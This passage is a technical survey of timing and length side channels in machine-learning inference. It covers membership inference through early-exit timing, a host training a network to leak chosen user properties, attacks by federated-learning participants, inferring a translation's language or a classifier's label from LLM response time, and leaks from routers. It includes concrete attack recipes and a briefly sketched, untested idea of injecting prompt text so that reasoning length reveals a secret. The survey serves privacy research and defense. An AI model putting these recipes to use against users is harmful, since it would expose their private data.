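Li, Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on six datasets in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022). Three datasets contained everyday pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), and the others contained shopping histories, places people had visited and hospital records from Texas. They added exits to eight network designs, giving each two to six exits, including the final one. Half of the test records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

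They started with three standard attacks, which differ in what the attacker can see:

- The gradient-based attack uses the network's internal calculations.
- The score-based attack uses the probabilities that the network assigns to each answer.
- The label-only attack uses just the final answer. The attacker alters the record until the answer changes, which usually takes a larger alteration if the record was in the training data.

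For all three, the attacker first trains a shadow model to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, they can use it to learn how members and non-members differ.

At first, early exits seemed to protect the training data. The score-based attack was right 71% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, but only 54% on a version with early exits. Li and colleagues found that shallow exits fit the training data less closely than deep ones, so their outputs differ less between training examples and other inputs.

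But the exit a record takes also helps show whether it was in the training data, because records that leave late are more likely to be non-members. When Li and colleagues gave the attack this information, its success rate on a WideResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 68% to 77%. The gradient-based attack gained least, probably because it already used nearly all the available information. The label-only attack gained more, but its gain may be exaggerated. Its score is an average over the exits, and if each exit counts equally, the few records that reach the deep exits, where more information leaks, have too much influence.

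An attacker who isn't told which exit a record took can work it out from the response time. They send the record themselves, so they can repeat the request as often as they like and don't need to intercept anyone's traffic. With ten timings per record, Li and colleagues identified the exit almost 100% of the time when each network had a graphics processor to itself. When four networks shared each processor, average accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100%, depending on the network and dataset. The attack still beat the standard version under sharing, but exit information improved it less.

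Network noise increases the number of requests needed. If the times of two neighboring exits differ by Δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the criterion that Li and colleagues use requires

N ≥ 2 × (1.96σ / Δ)²

requests per record. With noise of 10 milliseconds, exits 3 milliseconds apart need 86 requests, while exits 11 milliseconds apart need seven. An attacker who knew both exits' usual times and picked the nearer one would then be right about 92% of the time.

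The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the target's design. With a VGG-16 as the shadow model for a WideResNet-32, exit information still raised the success rate from 72% to 79%. But these rates would be much less useful if members were rare. If one candidate record in a hundred was in the training data, and the attack was right 77% of the time for both members and non-members, only about 3% of the records it flagged would be members.

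These attacks use timing in addition to the network's answers. Kalyanapu and colleagues used timing alone to infer whether an example was in the training data, with 81% accuracy, but their attack requires running a program on the server.

Li and colleagues propose a defense called TimeGuard, which delays each answer by a random amount. It computes the delay from the record and a secret key, so the same record always gets the same delay and an attacker can't average it out by resending the record. With enough delay, the attack did no better than the standard version. For records that aren't images, an attacker might get around this by averaging over many near-copies of a record. Changing a single entry would produce a new delay, and most of the copies would probably leave at the same exit.

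### A network built to leak

In the attack by Tian and colleagues, a cloud host that can't read its customers' data picks a property, such as "white man", and one exit of the network it supplies. It then trains the network so that inputs with the property usually leave at that exit and other inputs leave elsewhere. The property can be unrelated to the network's task, so a network that estimates age could reveal race.

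The exits in these tests had a confidence threshold of 0.9, so the host has to control the network's confidence without changing its answers. It does this in two ways.

The first is selective label smoothing. A normal training label for a picture of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. With ten categories and the setting used for one network, a smoothed label gives "cat" 0.4 and each of the other nine about 0.07. A network trained on smoothed labels still picks "cat", but its confidence is too low to trigger an exit. At the chosen exit, the host uses smoothed labels for inputs without the property and normal labels for inputs with it. At earlier exits it does the opposite, so that inputs with the property don't exit too soon. It trains later exits with normal labels.

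Smoothing makes the network less sure about one group but doesn't directly make it surer about the other. The host therefore adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

λ × Cov(H, z)

H is the entropy of the exit's prediction, z is 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the term's weight. The covariance is negative when inputs with the property have lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, so minimizing it widens the gap in confidence between the groups. The term has the opposite sign at earlier exits.

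In a test on face images, the full method caught 79% of the images of white men. It caught 4% without label smoothing and 73% without the covariance term. When the earlier exits were trained normally, it caught fewer than 1%, because nearly all of these images exited before reaching the chosen exit.

Tian and colleagues tested ten properties across four datasets. The table shows six of them, with precision and recall as defined earlier. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

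| Images | Property | Share with property | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grayscale picture | 10% | 77% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Faces of 50 people | White man | 15% | 96% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Child | 16% | 97% | 61% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Older person | 19% | 89% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Breast tissue | Adenosis | 7% | 43% | 54% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
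| Breast tissue | Fibroadenoma | 11% | 45% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The average F1 score across all ten properties was 0.73. The baselines, including two attacks on unmanipulated networks, averaged at most 0.25, and flipping a coin for each image would score about 0.20. Ordinary exits therefore revealed very little about these properties, and nearly all of the leak came from the manipulation.

The result for white men may not carry over to strangers. That network learned to recognize 50 particular people and was tested on other photographs of the same people, so the network could have learned which of the 50 were white men. The result for children is more convincing because UTKFace isn't limited to a fixed list of people. Precision would still fall if children were rarer in the photographs. The network sent roughly 0.3% of the other faces to the chosen exit, so if one photograph in a hundred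 showed a child, about 65% of the host's guesses would be right.

The host can also watch for several groups at once by assigning each group its own exit. In a test with white men, non-white men and non-white women, precision was above 83% and recall above 60% for every group.

### Why an enclave doesn't hide the exit

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. Customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the host with their data. But the host still passes each encrypted request in and the encrypted reply out, so it can time the interval between them with an ordinary clock.

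Tian and colleagues tested this on a rented cloud server with Intel's SGX enclave. They put the network, its software and the data inside the enclave, and recovered the exit from the running time with over 99.8% accuracy. On a graphics processor without an enclave, accuracy was over 99.2%. The smallest difference between neighboring exits was 1.04 milliseconds in the enclave and 0.26 milliseconds on the graphics processor, so the enclave version was easier to attack. This is at least partly because the enclave ran on a slower, general-purpose processor.

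Other customers' work could add noise to these times, as it did when Li and colleagues ran four networks on each graphics processor. But the host decides what else runs on the machine and could keep other work off it.

Many enclaves can prove to a customer which program they are running, but this wouldn't expose the attack, since the manipulated network is the program the customer agreed to use. An enclave could hide the exit by holding every reply until a fixed time had passed, but the customer would lose the faster replies that early exits are meant to provide.

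### Tampering from inside shared training

In federated learning, several organizations train one network without exchanging their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a joint network. Hospitals might do this because they can't share patient records.

*FedLeaks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) shows that an attacker who takes part in this process can deliberately create a timing leak in the joint network and exploit it later. Across three datasets and three adaptive network designs, the attack produced stronger leaks than honest training did. Defenses that work against accidental leaks didn't protect these networks adequately. They also reduced accuracy or speed so much that the networks would be impractical without extensive retraining or redevelopment.

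*FedSlowdown* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2026) reports a related attack in which one or more participants could reduce the efficiency of an adaptive network for medical images by up to 90–100%, making inference take 1.5 to 5 times as long. This gives an idea of how much influence a participant can have, but slowing a network down is a simpler goal than making it leak. If every image had to pass through the whole network, they would all take about the same time and the exits would reveal nothing.

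The attacks require very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What it reveals | Control over training | What the attacker times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference (Li and colleagues) | Whether a record was in the training data | None | The attacker's own requests, repeated if necessary |
| Malicious host (Tian and colleagues) | A chosen property of a user's input | Full | Each user's request, at the server |
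| Malicious participant (*FedLeaks*) | Private information about a user's input | A share | Users' requests, after training |

Membership inference is the easiest attack to attempt, since any customer can send requests. The malicious host needs the most control but is still realistic, because cloud companies already supply ready-made models and run them on their own machines. A malicious participant in shared training may not have access to the finished service's traffic, which they would need to use the leak.

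### Could a customer detect the manipulation?

Testing a supplied network's accuracy would probably not reveal manipulation. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, manipulation lowered accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points, and for five of the ten properties accuracy rose. These results somewhat understate the harm to accuracy, because the manipulated networks got an extra 100 passes through the training data. But a customer would have no clean version against which to compare accuracy or speed. Manipulation reduced one tissue classifier's speedup from 2.89 to 2.18 times, which would look normal to anyone who hadn't seen the original.

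A better test is to look at which inputs leave at each exit. In the network that singled out children, about 10% of test images left at the chosen exit, and 97% of those showed children. Someone who sorted a few hundred photographs by exit would probably notice the pattern, even without knowing what to look for. A customer without access to the network's internals could sort them by response time, as the host does. Tian and colleagues did not try this test, and it would work less well for a property that people can't easily see, such as a tissue type.

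A lopsided exit wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the network, because networks that nobody has altered can have one too. RANet's fastest group of mole images, for example, was 95% benign. But the leak matters more than its cause to a customer deciding whether to use the network.

Changing the network's settings or exits offers limited protection. The attack's precision stayed above 80% at every confidence threshold tested from 0.5 to 0.99. The attack still partly worked when the host supplied only the main network and the customer added and trained the exits, with an F1 score above 0.59 for both properties tested.

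Tian and colleagues tested two ways of blurring the signal. One lets an input exit early only some of the time, even when the network is confident about it. The other, which they simulated, adds a random amount of useless computation after each exit. Both weakened the attack but also reduced the speedup. Random delays should work better here than against membership inference, because the host can't resend a user's photograph to average them out. Tian and colleagues also suggest inspecting the network's parameters or training it further on trusted data, but did not test either.

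## What does the length of an answer or of hidden reasoning give away?

The time a model takes to finish an answer reveals roughly how many tokens it wrote, even if the service sends the whole answer at once. In experiments, this was usually enough to identify the language of a user's translations, and often enough to tell which of two labels a classifier had chosen. Reasoning models also write hidden text before they answer. The length of this text varies far more than the length of the answer, but nobody appears to have tested what an eavesdropper could learn from it.

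### From seconds to tokens

A model writes one step at a time, so

total time ≈ start-up time + number of tokens × time per token.

The start-up time covers the network, any queue at the server and the processing of the prompt. At 40 tokens a second, a 30-second wait means about 1,200 tokens, or 1,160 if the start-up took one second.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, measured the correlation between response time and answer length. It was at least 0.987 for four open models running on their own machine. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, it was 0.370, so length accounted for about 14% of the variation in time. They suspected that speculative decoding and similar optimizations, network congestion and other customers' requests weakened the correlation, but they did not separate the effects of these causes.

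Some commercial services are steadier, at least over short periods. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, sent the same drawing prompt to one of Anthropic's models at each of its five effort settings, which control how much work the model does:

| Effort | Tokens | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,998 | 23.8 s | 84 |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23.0 s | 86 |
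| High | 2,612 | 29.6 s | 88 |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | 78 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | 79 |

An observer who assumed 83 tokens a second would have estimated every length to within about 6%. But five requests can't show how much the speed changes when the service is busy.

Speculative decoding makes the estimate less certain because the time per token depends on the acceptance rate. With the cycle times from the earlier example, a 30-second wait could mean from about 1,600 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.5 to 3,400 at 0.9.

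An attacker who only wants to tell two kinds of request apart doesn't need the exact length of the answers. Answers take more time when they are longer or harder to draft, so the difference in time is larger if one kind gets answers that are both. If the longer answers are easier to draft, the two effects partly cancel.

### Recognizing a language

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give common letter sequences their own tokens, so words in a language that was rare in the training text break into many small pieces. According to research that Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie cite, tokenizers designed mainly for English can need up to 13 times as many tokens for such a language. Even multilingual tokenizers need 2.5 times as many for some languages.

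Their first attack targets a translation service. The attacker knows the language of the original text and wants to know the language of the translation, which may hint at the user's nationality or ethnicity. Since sentences vary in length, the number of tokens isn't very informative by itself. The attacker therefore calculates two ratios:

token density = bytes of output / tokens of output

length ratio = bytes of output / bytes of input

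Encryption doesn't hide the total number of bytes, and an observer can estimate the number of tokens from the response time. Suppose two translations are both 600 bytes long and the model writes 40 tokens a second. If one takes four seconds and the other eight, they contain about 160 and 320 tokens. That works out to about 3.75 and 1.9 bytes per token, so the translations are probably in different languages. The length ratio also helps to distinguish scripts, because computers usually store an English letter in one byte and a Russian letter in two.

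Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie profiled three translation models with 1,000 sentences per language. They then gave the attacker 50 translations from one user, all into the same language. With exact token counts and English originals, the attacker identified that language with an average precision of 82.5% for Tower, 77.3% for M2M100 and 80.6% for MBart50. Random guessing among the nine to twelve languages would be right 8% to 11% of the time.

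To test timing, they put the user's computer in an Amazon data center in Ohio and the model in Oregon. The service sent each translation in one piece. The attacker subtracted the round-trip time of a ping, a minimal test message, and treated the remaining time as proportional to the number of tokens. Precision was almost unchanged:

| Language of the translation | Tower | M2M100 | MBart50 |
|---|---|---|---|
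| Chinese | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Russian | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Korean | 100% | 60% | 78% |
| French | 91% | 83% | 100% |
| German | 63% | 44% | 59% |
| Spanish | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Portuguese | 73% | 75% | 34% |
| Average of all languages tested | 83% | 76% | 81% |

The attack works best on languages with a distinctive script or word structure, and often confuses related ones such as Spanish and Portuguese. With exact counts on Tower, average precision rose from 48% after one translation to 66% after ten. Conditions in the network test were favorable to the attacker, since the server handled one request at a time and no other user could delay a reply.

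The attacker does not need to profile the kind of text the user translates. When the user's texts came from a different collection, EuroParl, precision on Tower fell only to 79.1%. Token density alone gave about 70%, so Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie argue that a user's language could leak from any task, not just translation. They did not test other tasks, and an attacker would still need many replies in the same language.

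### Recognizing a label

The second attack targets applications that sort texts into two categories and explain each decision. If the model tends to write longer explanations for one category, an attacker can use the response time to guess the result. One of the twelve tasks in *Time Will Tell* was to decide whether two arguments were similar. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, wrote more when it decided they were not.

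The attacker profiles 100 inputs of each category and then sets a threshold that depends on the length of the input:

threshold = α × input length + β.

A reply with more tokens than the threshold goes into one category, and a shorter reply goes into the other.

The developer's prompt can strengthen or weaken this leak. Prompts for such tasks often include a few sample decisions for the model to imitate. When the samples for both categories had equally long explanations, the attack on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the samples exaggerated the model's tendency to explain one category at greater length, with three sentences for that category and one for the other, the rate rose to 79%. When the samples went against this tendency, the rate fell to 55%.

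The headline claim of more than 70% therefore applies to prompts that happen to make the leak worse. With such prompts and exact token counts, the attack averaged 86.9% accuracy for GPT-4o and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini across five tasks. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 by only about two percentage points.

Timing was less reliable than exact token counts for GPT-4o, whose time per token varied more than twofold with the load on OpenAI's servers. The attacker compensated by sending a test request every minute and using the latest speeds to convert the user's waiting time into tokens. With this correction, the attack was right 74.7% of the time. On one of the five test days, the correction improved the result by six percentage points.

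But if only one decision in twenty was positive, and the attack was right 75% of the time on both positive and negative decisions, about 14% of the decisions it flagged as positive would actually be positive.

### Making the lengths alike

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie propose three kinds of defense. The most direct defense against the language leak is a tokenizer that uses similar numbers of tokens in every language. Changing a model's tokenizer normally requires retraining the model from scratch, and nobody yet knows how the change would affect quality.

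A service could instead delay and pad every translation to match the most demanding language. For Tower, this would make replies take 93% longer on average, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. Replies would take about 13% longer for M2M100 and MBart50, whose token counts vary less between languages. Hiding the length of the text as well would require 67% more bytes for Tower and 108% more for the other two. These figures are calculated, and the paper reports no attack against padded translations.

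For classifiers, the simplest defense is to change the prompt. Asking for "a 60-word explanation" reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, averaged over three tasks that leaked heavily. It didn't help on Gemma 2, where the rate went from 79.3% to 80.3%. A developer can also choose sample explanations that counteract the model's tendency to write more for some classes than others, but overcorrecting reverses the difference. On one task, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time after such a change.

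Later studies have mostly used whole traces instead of length alone. Pouryousef and colleagues tested classifiers on six categories of prompt. A classifier given only the total volume of the response was right 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was 55% with timing features and 67% with all features of the response. Leaving total volume out of the full set made almost no difference. An eavesdropper who can see a stream therefore gains little from also knowing its total length. Length matters more when the service sends the answer in one piece.

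### How much a model thinks

According to OpenAI's developer guide, a reasoning model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens, depending on the problem. At 80 tokens a second, 400 hidden tokens take five seconds and 40,000 take more than eight minutes.

The visible answer may be a tiny part of what the model generates. In tests on mechanical simulation, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that reasoning raised the token count from several dozen to a few thousand, and response time stayed almost proportional to that count. If the answer is "yes" or "no", nearly all of the waiting time comes from the hidden reasoning, so making visible answers equally long would hide little.

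Developers or users can influence how much the model thinks by choosing an effort level. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels and describes them as a signal to the model, not a strict budget. OpenAI offers a similar scale, though the available levels differ between models. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the visible reply, so two replies of equal length can take very different amounts of time.

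Within each level, the model does less reasoning on requests that seem easy, much as an early-exit network does less work on easy inputs. OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens for simpler tasks. In what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude decides for each request whether to think before answering. A simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers longer reasoning. Willison's drawing prompt apparently got no reasoning at the low and medium levels.

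### What an outsider sees

An outsider sees a pause before the first visible text. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) timed this pause for GPT-5 in two test scenarios with multiple-choice questions:

| Effort | Median pause, first scenario | Median pause, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.9 s | 1.8 s |
| Low | 5.3 s | 10.0 s |
| Medium | 9.4 s | 21.3 s |
| High | 22.3 s | 37.4 s |

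At each effort level, the pause was about twice as long in the second scenario, so its length also depends on the request or conditions at the time. But raising the effort from minimal to high had a much larger effect. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the setting could easily mistake a simple question at high effort for a difficult one at low effort.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers can choose to receive a summary of the reasoning, which a second model writes and the service streams during the pause before the visible answer. An eavesdropper can also analyze the sizes and timing of the summary's packets. By default, Anthropic's recent models leave out the summary, so the visible answer starts sooner.

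Even without a summary, the response to a developer includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer returns in the next turn. If the size of this copy grows with the reasoning and Anthropic doesn't pad it, an eavesdropper between the application's server and Anthropic could estimate the reasoning's length without timing anything. The user's connection may not expose the length this way, since the server need not pass the copy on. This risk is inferred from the documented format, not from a measured leak.

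Newer interfaces make the pause harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that GPT-6 may begin a response while it is still thinking and add more detail later. OpenAI also advises developers who want a faster first token to have the model write a short preamble. In both cases, the first visible text no longer marks the end of the reasoning, so the attacker has to look for pauses later in the stream. Some of those pauses may come from web searches or other tools.

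Only the caller gets an exact count of hidden tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for these tokens as output and report their number with each response. One response shown in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) had 2,624 hidden tokens. Encryption hides this count from anyone watching the network, but the caller is often a company where many people may be able to read the usage records. Chen (2026) reports in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* that in organizations using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, every member can see the model, cost and timing of all the other members' requests.

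### Does the pause reveal the question?

No published experiment appears to use hidden reasoning time to infer a question's topic, difficulty or secret content. The risk is inferred from the results on answer length and from evidence that reasoning length depends on content.

*Predictive Auditing* provides some of that evidence. To catch providers that overcharge, it tries to predict the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible answer, which can work only if that number is related to them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) finds that difficulty has similar effects on the time people take over content-moderation decisions and the length of models' reasoning about them. A long pause might therefore show that a post was a borderline case for a moderation system.

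*Token Inflation* (2026) points out, however, that the same prompt and answer can come with reasoning of very different lengths, so an audit has to tolerate large deviations. An eavesdropper would face the same uncertainty with less information because, unlike the auditor, they can't read the prompt.

The attack would be most plausible against an application that always performs the same task at the same effort level. Suppose a medical triage tool uses 500 hidden tokens for routine cases and 4,000 for complicated ones (these numbers are invented). At 80 tokens a second, the pauses would last about 6 and 50 seconds, a difference that even a twofold change in server speed couldn't hide. It isn't known whether token counts in real applications differ this clearly between cases.

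An attacker who can add text to the prompt might be able to create differences in reasoning length rather than rely on natural ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, "Please think hard before responding" encourages Claude to think and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. An attacker could try to make the first instruction apply only if a secret in the prompt has a certain value, and the visible reply could be the same either way. This too is untested, and the model might refuse or think for a long time regardless.

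Secrets written in the reasoning text are a different kind of leak, because exploiting them requires reading the text, which a timing attacker does not need to do. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that reasoning models often write private data in their reasoning while keeping it out of their answers. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, revealed protected information only in the reasoning.

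### Routers

A service can also save work by sending easy requests to a smaller model. ChatGPT once did this automatically for many users, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI made automatic switching optional. With GPT-6, users choose a thinking level. Business customers can still let ChatGPT think longer automatically when a user has chosen the fastest level, and Enterprise administrators can control automatic routing. Developers can use routers from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenRouter, among others.

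Chen measured what a router's choices reveal by running public routers on 1.7 million real chat requests. One of them, RouteLLM, chooses between a strong and a weak model. At a setting where it sent half of ordinary requests to the strong model, it sent requests about harassment or self-harm there 19 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of similar length, and sexual requests 10 points more often. It sent medical requests there 31 points less often, but that figure is less certain because about 30% of the requests labeled medical were probably something else.

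One choice by the router is weak evidence, since a 19-point gap would let the attacker win the distinguishing game only 59.5% of the time. But the evidence accumulates over many requests. After 20 choices by RouteLLM, an attacker could tell a user who often asked medical questions from one who never did 71% of the time. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the attacker could do so up to 92% of the time, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

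Chen's study assumes an attacker who reads logs or bills, and it doesn't cover timing. But Pouryousef and colleagues showed that encrypted traffic can reveal which model answered. Their classifier picked the right model out of ten small open ones 95.7% of the time on prompts it had not seen, and 66.5% of the time from timing features alone. An eavesdropper could probably infer the router's choice of model from the traffic and then the likely topic from that choice, but no experiment appears to have tried this.

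A router can hide a request's topic by sending the strong model the same share of requests from each sensitive category as of other requests of similar length. In Chen's tests, this closed the gap when the router was given each request's category, and closed about half of it when a lightweight classifier predicted the category. On a benchmark, the change lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

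## Can the differences be measured over a real network?

A rejected draft can delay the next token by tens of milliseconds, while jitter on an ordinary internet connection shifts a packet's arrival by only about one millisecond. An eavesdropper can therefore measure many of these differences from far away. Server load is a bigger obstacle than jitter, because other customers' requests can cause delays as long as the ones the attacker is trying to measure.

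### Where the noise comes from

In *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020), Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues split a response time R into three parts:

R = t + b + J.

Here t is the average time the server spends on the request, b is the average time spent on everything else (mostly travel), and J is the random variation, or jitter. Only jitter can hide a difference in t. A long but steady delay adds the same amount to every measurement, so distance alone doesn't protect the user.

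Routers cause some of the jitter because packets that arrive faster than a router can forward them wait in a queue whose length keeps changing. The computers at either end add more. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Wallach and Riedi, 2009) examines response times over a local network and across the internet. In a 2007 draft of that paper, Crosby and colleagues report no significant correlation between jitter and the number of routers on the path, but they found that one network card produced 10 to 30 times as much jitter as another.

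The total variation in timing is small on most connections. In *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (2021), the standard deviation was 0.17 milliseconds within a university network and 0.78 milliseconds between Israel and the United States. Van Goethem and colleagues measured 1.03 milliseconds between two points in Europe and 32 milliseconds on Tor, where the traffic passed through six relays.

Language model servers add far more timing variation than a good network connection does. In *Isonomy*, a paper on hiding the timing of cached prompts, Sun and Xiao (2026) sent bursts of equally short requests to Anthropic's API. Within a burst, the wait for the first token typically varied by 100 to 190 milliseconds, at least a hundred times the jitter of a good connection.

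Queues mainly affect the first token, but batching can delay later ones too. vLLM and several other systems can generate tokens for some users in the same pass that processes part of another user's prompt. Measurements in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) imply that a full pass took about 150 milliseconds on one graphics processor. A cycle that normally takes 36 milliseconds could therefore take several times as long because another user submitted a long document. Services that process prompts on separate machines avoid this delay.

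Packets can also merge. Under Nagle's algorithm, a common networking rule, a computer waiting for confirmation of earlier data holds back small pieces of new data and sends them together. The pause between two tokens then disappears, although the combined packet is larger. In one simulation, McDonald and Bar Or treated packets that arrived within 5 milliseconds of each other as one.

### Microseconds in cryptography

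Attackers have exploited much smaller timing differences than these. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh extracted a web server's private key across a campus network, with three routers between them and the server. The key depended on a secret prime number, and the server's decryption time varied slightly depending on whether a number they chose was just above or below that prime. This let them work out the prime one binary digit at a time.

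The attack compared two guesses for each digit of the prime. For each guess, it timed 400 neighboring numbers seven times each and added up their typical times. A difference of about one millisecond between the two totals, or 2.5 microseconds per decryption, was enough. The attack needed only half of the prime's 512 digits to calculate the rest, so it took 1.4 million requests and about two hours.

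Crosby and colleagues estimated that the smallest timing difference an attacker could detect is 15 to 100 microseconds over the internet and about 0.1 microseconds on a local network. A 36-millisecond cycle is at least 360 times the internet limit.

### How many measurements are enough?

Suppose an attacker knows the average times of two kinds of request and wants to tell which kind produced a new set of measurements. The attacker averages n measurements and picks the nearer of the two known times. If the noise is normal, independent and has standard deviation σ, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a 5% error rate, half the gap Δ between the two times must equal 1.645 of these standard deviations, so

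n ≈ (3.29 × σ / Δ)².

By this calculation, the attacker needs 11 measurements when the noise equals the gap, and 98 when the noise is three times the gap. For a gap of 36 milliseconds, one measurement is enough if network jitter is 1 millisecond. With 150 milliseconds of noise, which is in the range seen on Anthropic's API, the attacker would need 188.

The formula is pessimistic for ordinary network jitter, as a comparison with Van Goethem and colleagues' results shows. They counted the requests needed for 95% accuracy on the European connection, using a different statistical test:

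| Gap | Formula, with 1.03 ms of noise | Requests needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 4,600 | 333 |
| 20 microseconds | 28,700 | 2,926 |
| 10 microseconds | 115,000 | 23,220 |

The likely reason is that jitter isn't normally distributed. Most packets take nearly the same time to arrive, but a few arrive very late, which inflates the standard deviation. Crosby and colleagues found that a low percentile of the measured times was much steadier than the mean or the median, and also better than the minimum.

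For a busy server, the formula can be too optimistic. If the server is slow for ten minutes, every measurement in that period is too long, and averaging them doesn't correct the error.

### One request, many pauses

An eavesdropper can't repeat the victim's request, but can take many timing measurements from a single streamed answer. With four-token drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.7, a 200-token answer takes about 72 cycles of drafting and verification.

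If the attacker only wants the average speed, network jitter hardly matters. A packet that arrives late lengthens the pause before it and shortens the pause after it by the same amount, so only the jitter of the first and last packets affects the total time. In the earlier example, 200 tokens took 2.6 seconds at an acceptance rate of 0.7 and 3.7 seconds at 0.5. That difference of 1.1 seconds is far larger than a millisecond of jitter at each end.

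Server delays don't cancel this way. When another user's prompt lengthens a cycle, everything after it arrives later, and easy text on a slow server can look like hard text on a fast one.

Recovering the speculation pattern is harder than measuring the average speed, because the attacker has to judge each pause separately. Suppose each token travels in its own packet, cycles take 36 milliseconds, and each packet has independent jitter with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The error in each measured pause then has a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds. An attacker who counts any pause longer than 18 milliseconds as a new cycle would misjudge about one pause in ten. With one millisecond of jitter, the attacker would almost never misjudge a pause. A classifier may be able to recognize a fingerprint despite some mistakes, since it can use the whole pattern.

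### Racing two requests

Van Goethem and colleagues found a way to avoid network jitter. The attacker puts two requests in the same network packet, so they arrive together and the server processes them at the same time. The attacker then records which answer the server sends first, not how long each one takes. Over the internet, 11 pairs of requests were enough to detect a difference of 10 microseconds, and about 40,000 pairs were enough to detect 0.1 microseconds.

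This method worked on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws. Searches with at least one result took slightly longer than searches with none. A malicious web page could make a manager's browser run two searches at once, and fewer than 20 of these pairs revealed whether a given word appeared in the manager's confidential reports.

A passive eavesdropper on a model service can't do this, because they don't control how the victim's request is sent. The malicious company in Carlini and Nasr's scenario might be able to, since it can make the user's device send the same hidden text with two different additions.

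Even then, racing removes only the noise from the network. Sun and Xiao's simultaneous requests to Anthropic's API came back in nearly random order. If each request has 150 milliseconds of independent, normal noise, the faster of two requests that differ by 36 milliseconds would come back first only 57% of the time. A majority vote would need about 150 pairs for a 5% error rate, so racing would save little over the 188 single timings. For the capability-gap attack, timing the pause between the first two tokens of one reply should work better, because both tokens come after the wait in the queue.

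A related method works well in the laboratory, where the attacker's requests share one server. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao studied prompt caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and answers faster when another prompt begins with the same text. Their attacker sends a test prompt in the middle of a burst of short requests and counts how many passes the server needs to finish them. The server answers requests that finish in the same pass together, so the count stays correct despite timing errors of up to about 38 milliseconds.

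On one vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt was about 99% accurate at detecting whether someone else had recently sent a given text of 256 tokens or more. The method depends on no other request arriving during its burst of requests. Nobody appears to have tried it on speculative decoding.

### Speculative decoding over 1,500 miles

Wei and colleagues compared packet sizes with packet times over a long-distance connection. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model with the EAGLE drafter on a rented cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the simulated user. The attacker first profiled each of 50 medical questions 30 times, then recorded the user's encrypted packets and tried to identify which question the user had asked.

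vLLM normally sends all the tokens from one cycle together. For the timing comparison, Wei and colleagues modified it to send each token in a separate packet, as they believed ChatGPT did. They simulated a busy server by drawing cycle times from a log-normal distribution, in which a few cycles take far longer than the rest. The random forest's accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing, was:

| Temperature | Packet sizes | Arrival times | Arrival times, simulated load |
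|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of arrival times to network congestion. Congestion may not be the whole explanation, since jitter is typically a millisecond and shouldn't hide pauses of tens of milliseconds. Packet sizes also carry more information than arrival times, because they reflect word lengths as well as token counts.

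The timing attack could probably be stronger too. Its classifier used the delays between packets directly. An attacker could first use the long pauses to divide the packets into cycles and then count the packets in each, which would recover the speculation pattern. The size attack already did something similar by adding up the sizes of packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other.

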